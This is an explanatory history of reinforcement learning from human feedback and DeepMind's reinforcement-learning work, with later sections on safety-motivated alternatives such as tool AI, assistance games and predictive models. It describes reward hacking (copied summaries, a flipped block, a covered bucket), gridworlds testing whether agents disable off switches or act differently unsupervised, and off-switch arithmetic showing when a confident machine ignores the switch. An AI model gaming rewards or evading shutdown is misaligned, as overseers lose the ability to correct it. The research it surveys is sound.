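For the prompt $x$, the labeler chose response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B. In the second case, training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

In the third step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an RL algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI used PPO, an algorithm that John Schulman and others there had published in 2017. The full reward includes a penalty:

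$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the new model is a hundred times as likely as the old one to write a response, that response loses $0.1 \times \ln 100 \approx 0.46$ points.

The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for text similar to what labelers have judged. When Ziegler and colleagues removed it in a test that rewarded cheerful writing, the model produced meaningless strings of repeated words, such as "easily easily easily!", that scored well. They also show that the best possible policy under the penalty multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up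 to 1. If the original model is equally likely to write two responses that score 2 and 1, the ideal new model writes the higher-scoring one about 73 percent of the time when $\beta = 1$ and more than 99.99 percent of the time when $\beta = 0.1$. With a weak penalty, small differences in score therefore largely determine what the model writes, even when the scores are wrong.

This is a narrow form of reinforcement learning. An Atari agent makes thousands of moves that change what happens next. When OpenAI first used RLHF on GPT models, each episode ended after the model wrote one response and received one reward, so the model had little to gain from long-term planning.

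### Robots, stories and summaries, 2017–2020

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, trained agents that never saw the true reward. Labelers watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the better clip in each pair. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) with the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were mixed. The agent beat one standard RL algorithm at the racing game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, but never got past the first level of Qbert.

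In the most striking result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. People could recognise a good backflip, although nobody had a formula for one. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1 percent of what the agents did. The team estimated that training on an Atari game cost about $25 for computing and $36 for human labour at the US minimum wage.

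The team also found that a learned reward can teach the wrong behaviour. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. To prevent this, labelers had to keep judging the agent's new behaviour as it learned.

In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2. They needed only 5,000 judgments, each a choice among four continuations, to make its stories more cheerful or more vivid. Labelers preferred the new model's text to the original's 88 percent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 percent for vividness.

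Summaries were harder. After 60,000 judgments, labelers preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96 percent of the time, a suspiciously high rate. The model mostly copied whole sentences from the post. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some labelers seem to have judged accuracy quickly by looking for copied text. This was a mild case of reward hacking, in which the model exploited a shortcut in people's judgment instead of a glitch in a game.

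A cruder demonstration came from a bug that reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty during an overnight training run. As a result, the model still wrote fluent English but was trained to get the lowest scores. The instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so by the time the researchers woke up, the model wrote only sexually explicit text, even in response to innocent prompts.

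Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to the Reddit summaries with larger models and much closer supervision of the labelers. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 percent. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, which explained part of their advantage, about a third of it for the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

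They also trained a series of models with weaker and weaker penalties, so that training optimized harder for the reward model's score, and asked people to judge the results. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries people liked less. The robot that earned reward for using bleach fails in the same way. RLHF replaces a reward that a designer wrote with one learned from human feedback, which usually matches what people want more closely but still imperfectly.

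### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended training on human feedback from single tasks to almost anything a customer might ask. About 40 contractors wrote example answers or ranked the model's answers, mostly for prompts that OpenAI's customers had submitted. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers to about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000, and ran reinforcement learning on another set of 31,000. It called the result InstructGPT.

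Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. When the two models were the same size, labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompts included carefully chosen examples. In tasks such as summarizing a text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It also followed harmful instructions, writing more toxic text than GPT-3 when prompted to, though it wrote less when prompted to be respectful.

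Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop-days of compute, less than 2 percent of what went into training GPT-3. The training at first made the model somewhat worse on standard tests of language skills. The researchers called this loss an "alignment tax", and removed most of it by mixing in some ordinary text prediction during RL. They wanted to keep the tax low because developers might not adopt a safety method that made models worse.

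In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for all its customers. Sutskever told Kahn that general-purpose AI "must not just be smart, but safe". Kahn pointed out that most businesses also want reliability once a model is capable enough, so the change served OpenAI's sales as well as its stated mission.

ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said it trained the model the same way as InstructGPT, with slightly different data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies. The underlying model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. OpenAI credited RLHF with large reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs. It also said RLHF made ChatGPT ramble, because trainers preferred long answers that looked thorough. The reward model that Stiennon and colleagues had built two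 years earlier was already biased towards length.

### Replacing the human judges

In December 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a variant that needs far fewer human judgments. Its researchers wrote a short list of principles, called the constitution, mostly about avoiding harm. The model answered provocative prompts, criticized its own answers using one of the principles, and rewrote them. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. Next, a model picked which of two answers better fitted a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it for RL as before. The model's choices replaced human judgments of harmfulness, but people still judged how helpful the answers were.

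Anthropic used a model to judge outputs against a set of principles. It presented this partly as a safety measure, because people will need help supervising systems whose work they cannot easily check. The method also saved money and spared workers from reading offensive text. However, the judging model may misinterpret the principles, and any error it makes becomes part of the reward.

In 2026 laboratories still train chatbots partly with RLHF and variants that use model judges. These methods mainly shape a model's tone, how helpful it is, and what it refuses to do. For skills such as mathematics and programming, laboratories rely more on rewards from programs that check the model's work.

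### Why safety researchers wanted it

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) explains why he worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people, perhaps with AI assistance, evaluate a system's actions and train it to take the ones they rate highly. He expected this to fail eventually, since people can't evaluate everything well and a deceptive system could behave well until it was too late. But most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought the approach was impractical because human evaluations cost too much, and they had little interest in its deeper problems while no basic version existed.

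Christiano meant RLHF as a first step towards debate and amplification, which both need a way to train a model on scarce human judgments. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of a model, and the model learns to match the result. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in 2017 and later led the language work, planned to start with RLHF and go on to debate. This account dates from after ChatGPT's release, but earlier papers support it. Christiano and colleagues cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2017, and Ziegler and colleagues named debate and amplification as reasons to work with language in 2019. They also expected better performance, and wrote that the work mattered for both capability and safety.

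The classic warnings were about machines that maximize a reward. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 without one, and its own safety researchers were the ones who brought RL to the GPT models. Some critics consider this a mistake because they think a model that only predicts text is safer. Christiano doubts that this is true when the models being compared are equally useful. He adds that if RLHF has special dangers, people are far more likely to avoid them by studying it than by hoping that nobody thinks of it.

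He pointed out a weakness in his own case. Most of the work that was supposed to follow RLHF did not go well with models of GPT-3's size. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with one of OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models, and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Safety researchers might therefore have lost little by waiting for others to develop RLHF.

### Would others have done it anyway?

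Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, commented on the post to dispute Christiano's claim that RLHF had so far mattered little to AI companies' profits. He found the claim baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success, because he saw RLHF as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. About two and a half years separated the two, and he argued that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system in that time. He did not count Anthropic, because many of its staff had come from the same group at OpenAI.

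Christiano replied that others would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially. He believed that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, an RL specialist who turned to language models after GPT-3's success, would have used RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety and would have avoided RLHF if someone had convinced him that it would speed up commercialization. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. OpenAI lists Schulman first in its acknowledgments for ChatGPT, which fits Christiano's account, but Schulman had also co-written *Concrete Problems*, which fits Habryka's.

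Research from the time is better evidence, and it supports Christiano. He and his colleagues built on academic work from 2012 in which researchers had already trained agents from people's preferences, though on much simpler tasks. The penalty for drifting from the original model came from Natasha Jaques and others, who had used it to generate music and dialogue. In 2019, as Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged, a separate group under Florian Böhm trained a reward model on human ratings of summaries and optimized against it with RL. OpenAI's safety team was not alone in having the idea, though it pursued it at a larger scale and for longer.

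The two also disagreed about whether RLHF was necessary. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. He thought it mattered more that ChatGPT was a free, easy-to-use chatbot released when few people knew how good language models had become. As evidence, he said he had seen only modest differences between two models that OpenAI sold to developers. OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on outputs that people rated highly, without a reward model, and had used full RLHF to train text-davinci-003. One commenter who used these models most days agreed that the big improvement had come earlier, with text-davinci-002. Another, who had tried text-davinci-002 in small Turing tests, found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue.

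OpenAI's own experiments suggest a larger difference than Christiano allowed. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred InstructGPT about 73 percent of the time over a model of the same size trained only to imitate human answers. OpenAI also had a theoretical reason to expect a gap. The best answer depends on the information the model has, but imitation trains it to answer as if it had the human writer's knowledge, which raises the risk that it will make things up.

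But neither experiment tested the best possible imitation. Stiennon and colleagues noted that they could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality human demonstrations for comparison. Text-davinci-002 is also an ambiguous case, because it too depended on human ratings and some people in the discussion counted its training as a simple kind of RL. If so, Christiano's example shows only that OpenAI could have done without the reward model and PPO, not that it could have done without human feedback.

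### Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine, based on an OpenAI model. Users soon discovered its internal name, Sydney, and had conversations in which it insulted and threatened them. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations without using RLHF. Habryka considered this close to a natural experiment, because Microsoft had apparently used the next best method for months and the product was, he wrote in the same discussion, "economically unviable".

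Another participant agreed that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, but thought that good imitation data would have done much better. Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and an early 2022 version of Google's LaMDA, both trained without RLHF, did not. Unlike ChatGPT, Sydney could also search the web, which let users plant text for it to find, and Microsoft confirmed in March that it ran on GPT-4, a stronger model than ChatGPT's. Comparing Sydney with ChatGPT therefore doesn't isolate the effect of training, and the comparison relies on a guess about how Sydney was trained.

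Habryka's comparison does support a narrower point. One commenter suggested that RLHF might do little to improve a model's good answers but a lot to prevent its worst ones, which ordinary benchmarks barely measure. A large company with a reputation to protect may care most about those. If this is right, a modest average difference between two models could still decide whether a company is willing to release one.

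### Days or months

Christiano and Habryka both estimated how much all this had hastened powerful AI. In a footnote to his post, Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early language models as well as RLHF, had sped up AI progress in that period by a few tenths of a percent. Over four years, 0.3 percent is about four days, which fits his estimate of "a few days".

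Habryka estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano thought this was absurd until he learned that Habryka was counting everything companies spent on AI, which Habryka put at $200 to $500 billion for 2023. Christiano was probably willing to accept an increase of that size, which is 2 to 5 percent of the total. If progress were proportional to spending, one year of such an increase would speed it up by 7 to 18 days. Returns to investment usually diminish, so Christiano guessed that one year would speed it up by less than a week. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT sped up progress by one to four weeks overall.

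Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought money prompted by ChatGPT would go more directly into advanced AI than most AI spending, and he saw some chance of a much larger effect if ChatGPT set off a race between Microsoft and Google. He was more worried about the number of companies in the race than about those 8 to 16 weeks.

These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least 4 to 8 weeks. On Christiano's estimate, RLHF's share would be only a small part of one to four weeks, because he thought OpenAI could have released a similar product without it. They disagreed less about how much ChatGPT mattered than about how much of its impact to credit to RLHF. Both relied on guesses about investment that they could not check. Habryka's worry about a race looks better founded now than it did in early 2023, since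 Google and Microsoft both greatly expanded their AI work, but that is evidence about the effect of ChatGPT's release and only indirectly about RLHF.

### RLHF on the four tests

The timing is consistent with safety arguments having influenced the development of RLHF. The argument that people cannot write down everything they want as a reward was well known by 2016, and the first RLHF paper appeared in 2017. The researchers gave safety as a reason from the start, several years before they could have known that the method would help make a famous product.

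The cost test gives a less clear result. Early on, OpenAI's safety team used researchers' scarce time, thousands of hours of labelers' work and a lot of computing on a method that had no customers. This suggests that the team believed the safety argument, although it also hoped for more capable models. By 2022 customers preferred models trained this way, and OpenAI gave up nothing by adopting the method.

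RLHF would probably have been developed without the safety researchers, but later or in a cruder form. Others had most of the techniques it needed, and any company that wanted to sell a chatbot would have had reason to train it on what people liked. But the safety researchers built the version that OpenAI used. Their argument changed how laboratories fine-tune language models and led them to use more reinforcement learning, though most of the models' abilities still came from pretraining.

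## DeepMind's move from games to language models, 2010–2023

DeepMind, the London laboratory that worked with OpenAI on the 2017 paper about human preferences, came to large language models later than OpenAI did. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. DeepMind relied more heavily on reinforcement learning than any other leading laboratory, even though Legg was warning about superintelligent machines before the company existed. If fear of reward maximizers was going to turn any laboratory away from reinforcement learning, it should have affected DeepMind.

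### What the founders feared

On 31 October 2009 Legg gave a talk in London on machine superintelligence. He ended with what he called the Halloween Scenario, which Wood (2009) described in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. Legg expected that by the early 2020s researchers would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward, and that many groups would be building brain-like general AI. Some would get promising results, which would give them access to the largest supercomputers, but there would still be no practical theory of how to make such a system safe.

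The machine in this scenario learned at least partly by reinforcement, and within about a year Legg had co-founded a company to build something like it. His 2011 answers to a questionnaire in LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* help to explain why. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He didn't know how likely it was that humans would go extinct within a year or so of human-level AI: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." But when the interviewer asked whether safety had to come first, Legg saw a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody knew how a human-level AI would work, and he thought abstract analysis of its dangers would be very shaky until somebody did.

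This reasoning resembles Anthropic's later argument that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models. It gives someone worried about AI a reason to build it, but it doesn't favor any particular training method.

Hassabis worried more about who would build AI. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby writes in his 2026 history of DeepMind that Hassabis thought a single project without rivals, a "singleton", offered the best chance of safe AI. *Book review*, a discussion of the history on the forum LessWrong, quotes Mallaby's description of the plan for elite scientists to work together in a secluded research centre. When Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google, he bargained for an oversight committee and invited Elon Musk to sit on it, according to *Book Review* on the blog Millicosm. Musk helped to found OpenAI in 2015, and the committee came to nothing. These plans were for controlling AI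 once it existed, and they could have been applied with any training method.

### Why DeepMind chose reward

Legg's reason for favouring RL was theoretical. With the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, he had defined intelligence as the ability to earn reward across many environments, and he made this definition the centre of his 2008 doctoral thesis:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

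Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward there. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that can simulate the environment, so simple environments get more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

Nobody can compute $K$ in general, and its value depends on the machine that runs the program. Legg still called this dependence an unresolved problem in a late 2023 interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. But anyone who accepted the definition had an obvious research plan: train agents to earn reward in more and more kinds of environment. In 2011 Legg said that AI would be getting close to human level when a machine could learn a wide range of games from raw perception and carry its understanding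 from one to another.

Hassabis had considered language and rejected it. His business plan listed the idea that "language is intelligence expressed" among "mistaken yet highly influential hypotheses", according to *The Infinity Machine*, an excerpt from Mallaby's book in UX Magazine. His main objection was the grounding problem. A 1990s AI database could contain the statement that a dog has legs, but the program could not connect the word "legs" to the legs in a picture. Hassabis thought a machine would have to act, in a robot body or a simulation, before it could understand something like weight.

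He also thought human behaviour was far too varied for any body of text to capture. He told Mallaby that he would once have estimated its complexity at perhaps $10^{50}$ bits, but that the roughly 14 trillion words on the internet turned out to cover most of it. He now thinks that language provides more grounding in the world than he had assumed, and that models also gain some from the people who rate their answers.

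Hassabis gave this explanation after ChatGPT's release, but he was admitting a misjudgement, and the business plan shows that he held the view at the start. Neither objection concerned safety. He considered the main alternative to RL and rejected it because he thought it wouldn't work.

### From Atari to "Reward is enough"

By 2015 DeepMind had extended its Atari method from seven games to 49. In March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo first learned to imitate human experts and then improved by playing against itself. Its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero (both 2017) used no human games. AlphaZero learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go.

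AlphaZero's network takes a position and estimates which moves are promising and who will win. A search program uses those estimates to explore continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. After each game, training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search favored and the actual result. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. The only reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

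The theoretical warnings were easy to set aside when working on board games. The cleaning robot that earns reward for using bleach goes wrong because its reward differs from what its owner wants. In Go, the designers want the program to win and reward it for winning, so getting better at maximizing reward only makes it play better.

In 2021 David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and three colleagues published *Reward is enough*, the programme's boldest statement. They hypothesized that maximizing reward in a rich enough environment could produce perception, social intelligence, language and other abilities associated with intelligence. In one example, an agent earns a point for every round pebble it collects. To do this very well, it might need to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, or even build a company that collects pebbles.

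Omohundro had reasoned in much the same way about a chess-playing robot in 2008, and concluded that a simple goal could make a powerful machine dangerous. In "Reward Is Enough", Silver and three colleagues drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same kind of inference, that a simple reward might be enough to produce general intelligence. They doubted that modelling a body of text could do the same, because people use language to get things done in particular situations. They published the paper a year after GPT-3, so the success of language models had not changed their minds. Silver and one of his co-authors, Richard Sutton, returned to the theme in 2025 in "The Era of Experience".

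### The safety team's work on RL agents

Legg recalled in the interview that around 2013 DeepMind hired its first safety researcher, who agreed to work on safety only part-time because he feared that dropping other research would hurt his career. A few years later DeepMind had a team that published regularly on how RL agents go wrong.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Jan Leike, Legg and six others built eight small grid worlds, each testing for one kind of failure. The agent saw a reward, while the researchers scored it on a separate performance measure that it could not see. In one world, the agent earned reward for tomatoes that looked watered. It could water them, or step onto a square where a bucket covered its view and made every tomato look watered. Others tested whether an agent would disable an off switch or behave differently when its supervisor was away. The team tried two standard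 RL algorithms, and neither solved the set satisfactorily.

Victoria Krakovna, one of the eight, also collected real cases of specification gaming, another name for reward hacking. DeepMind published an article about the list in 2020, when it had about 60 entries. One came from DeepMind's robotics research, in which a simulated arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the block over. Krakovna and her co-authors wrote that such tricks are a good sign to someone developing RL algorithms, because they show that the algorithm can find clever solutions, and the fault lay in the task the designers had specified.

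DeepMind therefore had a well-documented list of the dangers, some of which a founder had helped write. But its safety researchers treated the failures as problems to solve within RL. In 2018, Leike, Legg and others proposed replacing the hand-written reward with one learned from people, which agents would still maximize by RL. This extended the method they had developed with OpenAI.

### Irving's memo and Gopher

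In October 2019 Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on human feedback and debate at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind. According to Hao, he soon circulated a memo he had brought with him. It argued for scaling up language models and for the "pure language hypothesis", roughly the idea that a system could reach general intelligence through language alone. Hassabis's business plan had called a similar hypothesis a mistake.

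DeepMind's culture was also an obstacle. *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, an essay by a former researcher there, gives three reasons why OpenAI built it first. GPT-3 was not aimed at a specific problem that a laboratory could solve, as Go and protein folding were. Comparatively few of its authors had elite academic backgrounds in machine learning, and conference reviewers often rejected such work as "just engineering". It was also an expensive gamble on an uncertain result. Mallaby likewise reports that Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". Neither source gives fear of what a language model might do as a reason.

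Hao writes that DeepMind put more resources into language because of GPT-3, released in mid-2020. The result was Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model larger than GPT-3. DeepMind announced it in December 2021, but a LessWrong post, *Is the scaling race finally on*, dates the model to December 2020. If so, DeepMind finished it about seven months after the GPT-3 paper came out. Having people already working on language models would have helped DeepMind collect the text and train a model of that size so quickly. Jack Rae, who led Gopher, had been publishing on language modelling before GPT-3, so Irving was not the only person at DeepMind who could have started the project.

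Irving was certainly central to this work. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Donato and colleagues, 2021) lists 80 authors, with Irving last, after Hassabis, in the place that usually goes to a senior leader of the work. It gives the usefulness of language models for developing safe AI as a central motivation. In DeepMind's announcement, *Language modelling at scale*, Rae, Irving and the ethics researcher Laura Weidinger similarly saw "tremendous potential" for building advanced systems that people could use safely and efficiently. These statements are better evidence than an interview from after ChatGPT, since nobody had yet made much money from chatbots. But they date from two years after the memo, and safety and ethics researchers helped write them.

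By July 2022 Geoffrey Irving led DeepMind's scalable alignment team. The AXRP podcast episode *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022) covers three of his papers, all on language models. In one, a language model wrote test questions to draw harmful answers from another. DeepMind's safety research had moved from gridworlds to text, along with the rest of the field.

### Sparrow, ChatGPT and the merger

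At DeepMind, as at OpenAI, safety researchers brought RL to language models. In September 2022 DeepMind published a paper on Sparrow, a chatbot based on a 70-billion-parameter model. Irving was again the last author. The team wrote 23 rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to be human. Raters compared Sparrow's answers and tried to trick it into breaking a particular rule. The researchers trained one reward model on the raters' preferences and another to detect broken rules, then used RL to improve Sparrow's score on both. Raters who tried to make it break a rule succeeded 8 percent of the time, about a third as often as with a simpler version.

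DeepMind had not opened Sparrow to the public when OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then declared a "code red" and demanded that DeepMind turn to building a large language model, according to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, which draws on Mallaby's book. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, under Hassabis. At about that time he told Mallaby "This is wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". The new Google DeepMind released its first Gemini models that December. Hassabis ran the laboratory until he stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

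The founders still saw a role for RL. Hassabis said in June 2023 that Gemini would combine some of AlphaGo's strengths with the abilities of language models. Legg told the Dwarkesh Podcast that current models mostly imitate their data, and that real creativity needs search, as when AlphaGo found a move that human players would almost never have chosen. In the theory behind his thesis, adding search and a reward signal to an excellent predictor produces a powerful general agent, and he thought language models had supplied much of the predictor.

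When the interviewer asked Legg whether rewarding a model for seeming ethical could teach it to deceive, he replied that "reinforcement does have some dangerous aspects to it" and that checking the model's reasoning was more robust. Fourteen years after the Halloween talk, he still expected powerful AI to involve reinforcement and still worried about its dangers.

### Did safety arguments move DeepMind?

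The founders' fears came early enough to influence the choice of RL, but there is no sign that they did. Legg and Hassabis explained the choice by their theories of intelligence, and their precautions dealt with oversight and rivals. They expected RL to work best, so choosing it did not mean giving up performance for safety. A founder who shared Legg's definition of intelligence but not his worries would probably have hired the same people and started with the same games.

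There is a stronger case that Irving's memo influenced the turn to language. It came before GPT-3, and it went against what DeepMind's leaders believed and what its researchers got credit for. But the argument Hao describes is mainly about capability, even though a safety researcher made it, and DeepMind committed serious money only after a rival had shown that the method worked. At Meta, GPT-3 prompted researchers to ask for similar resources, and their leaders refused. DeepMind may have agreed partly because Irving had already argued for language models, but the difference may also be due to Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who disliked the whole approach. Without Irving, DeepMind would probably have built a large language model somewhat later, and ChatGPT would have forced it to by 2023 in any case.

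Safety concerns may have affected how quickly DeepMind released its models more than how it trained them. DeepMind kept Gopher private for about a year and did not release Sparrow to the public, and in January 2023 Hassabis publicly urged the industry not to "move fast and break things". Holding back was little commercial disadvantage while nobody was making much money from chatbots. After ChatGPT the disadvantage was obvious, and by March 2023 Google had opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public.

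## Alternatives proposed on safety grounds, 2012–2026

OpenAI and DeepMind kept training RL agents while some of their own researchers published warnings about such agents. Other writers argued that advanced AI should take a different form, such as a tool that only gives advice or a model that only makes predictions. Safety was a large part of the case for each design, so these proposals are the most direct attempts to change the training paradigm by argument.

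### Tools, services and assistants

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that studied the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between agents and tools. In Karnofsky's account, both calculate which action would do most to raise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool only shows it to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. Google Maps, for instance, finds a good route but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought a very capable tool could be much safer than an agent, because a person would see each plan before anything happened. His proposal concerned how people would use a system, so developers could have trained the tool with RL, text prediction or any other method that gave good answers.

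Gwern Branwen replied in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that economic pressure would turn such tools into agents. Requiring a person to approve every step slows a system down. If a program takes one second per step and a person takes 30 seconds to approve it, a 200-step job takes about 103 minutes with approval and just over three without. Branwen also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem should learn more than one that passively receives its data, and RL is a natural way to train a system to make those choices. If so, even a customer who wants only advice would get better advice from an agent.

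Events have mostly followed Branwen's forecast. When ChatGPT launched, it was close to the tool Karnofsky had described, although OpenAI had not designed it as a safe substitute for agents. Within four months, OpenAI was giving it plugins to browse the web and run code. Karnofsky had joined OpenAI's board in 2017, when the grantmaker he then led committed $30 million to the laboratory. OpenAI's leaders therefore had ample opportunity to hear his argument, but they continued training agents to play Dota 2.

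Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very capable AI could be a large collection of systems rather than a single machine. Each system in these "comprehensive AI services" would have a bounded task and limited time and computing power. One might translate documents, another might design chips, and others would develop and test new services. Developers could train any of them with RL. Drexler stressed that reward adjusts a system during training, and that the finished system need not seek it. Safety would come from the limits on each task. A translation service would not need extra computers once it had finished the document, and other services could check its work.

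Critics doubted that a collection of services could compete with a general agent, because what a general system learns from one task can help it with others, and a job such as running a company does not divide neatly into bounded parts. GPT-3 supported the first point a year later, when one network learned to translate, summarize and answer questions from the same training. Laboratories now run many copies of a model on limited tasks, which slightly resembles what Drexler described. But the copies come from one general network, and no leading laboratory built its strongest system from separately trained services.

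Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed to keep the reward but make the machine uncertain about it. Russell and three colleagues set out the mathematics in 2016, and his book *Human Compatible* (2019) brought the idea to a wider public. In an assistance game, a person and a machine both try to maximize the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to infer it from what the person says and does. This gives the machine a reason to leave its off switch alone. Let $U$ be the value to the person of some action, with 0 for switching off:

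$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\geq\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

The left side is the expected value to the machine of letting a person who knows $U$ decide. The right side is the highest expected value it can get by deciding by itself. Suppose the action is worth 10 with 70 percent probability and −15 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 2.5 on average, but letting the person decide is worth 7, because the person will block the action if it is bad.

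The machine's reason to defer weakens as it grows more confident, because people make mistakes. If the machine is 95 percent sure that the action is worth 10, and the action is otherwise worth −15, acting alone has an expected value of 8.75. Deferring to a person who decides wrongly one time in ten is worth only $0.9 \times 9.5 - 0.1 \times 0.75 \approx 8.48$, so the machine should ignore the switch. That is fine if its estimate is right, but people want an off switch mainly for when the machine is confident and wrong. In 2017, the researcher Ryan Carey showed that errors in the machine's model of the person can remove its reason to defer.

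Assistance games are also hard to solve. One of the larger demonstrations, from Russell's group at Berkeley in 2025, was an assistant that helps a player build houses in the video game Minecraft without knowing the plan. The leading laboratories use a related method, RLHF, in which they learn the reward from people. But they then train the language model to score highly on the reward model's single best guess, which leaves out most of the uncertainty that Russell relied on for safety.

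### Leaving language models as predictors

Once GPT-3 existed, critics of reward maximizers could point to a powerful system trained without reward. In September 2022 the pseudonymous LessWrong writer janus published *Simulators*, which compares a text predictor to a physics simulation. Given the start of a story, the model predicts how it continues, including what characters with goals would do next. The goals belong to the characters, since the same network can continue the speech of a doctor or a murderer and training has never rewarded it for bringing about what either wants. Janus did not conclude that prediction is automatically safe, because a good enough predictor could simulate a very capable agent with any goal.

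*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, turned this view into a plan. Developers would pretrain a model and then, instead of rewarding it for useful work, give it the beginning of a useful document to continue. To get safety research, they might supply the title page of an excellent paper from some future year. But the model has to infer who wrote the paper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans write 90 percent of future papers and AIs write the rest, and that one in a thousand human papers and one in ten AI papers are good enough to match the title page. The probability that an AI wrote this one is then $0.01/0.0109$, or about 92 percent. The model would imitate that AI, which might have dangerous aims. Hubinger and his colleagues therefore advised asking only for work that capable people could plausibly have produced, which limits how useful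 the method can be.

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that even agents could be fairly safe if developers built them out of language models. These programs, known as language agents, repeatedly call a language model and store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary text. Their main example was from Smallville, a simulated town where each agent starts with a written backstory, records what it observes and uses a language model to plan its day. One agent, Sam Moore, began a day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it persuading the neighbours.

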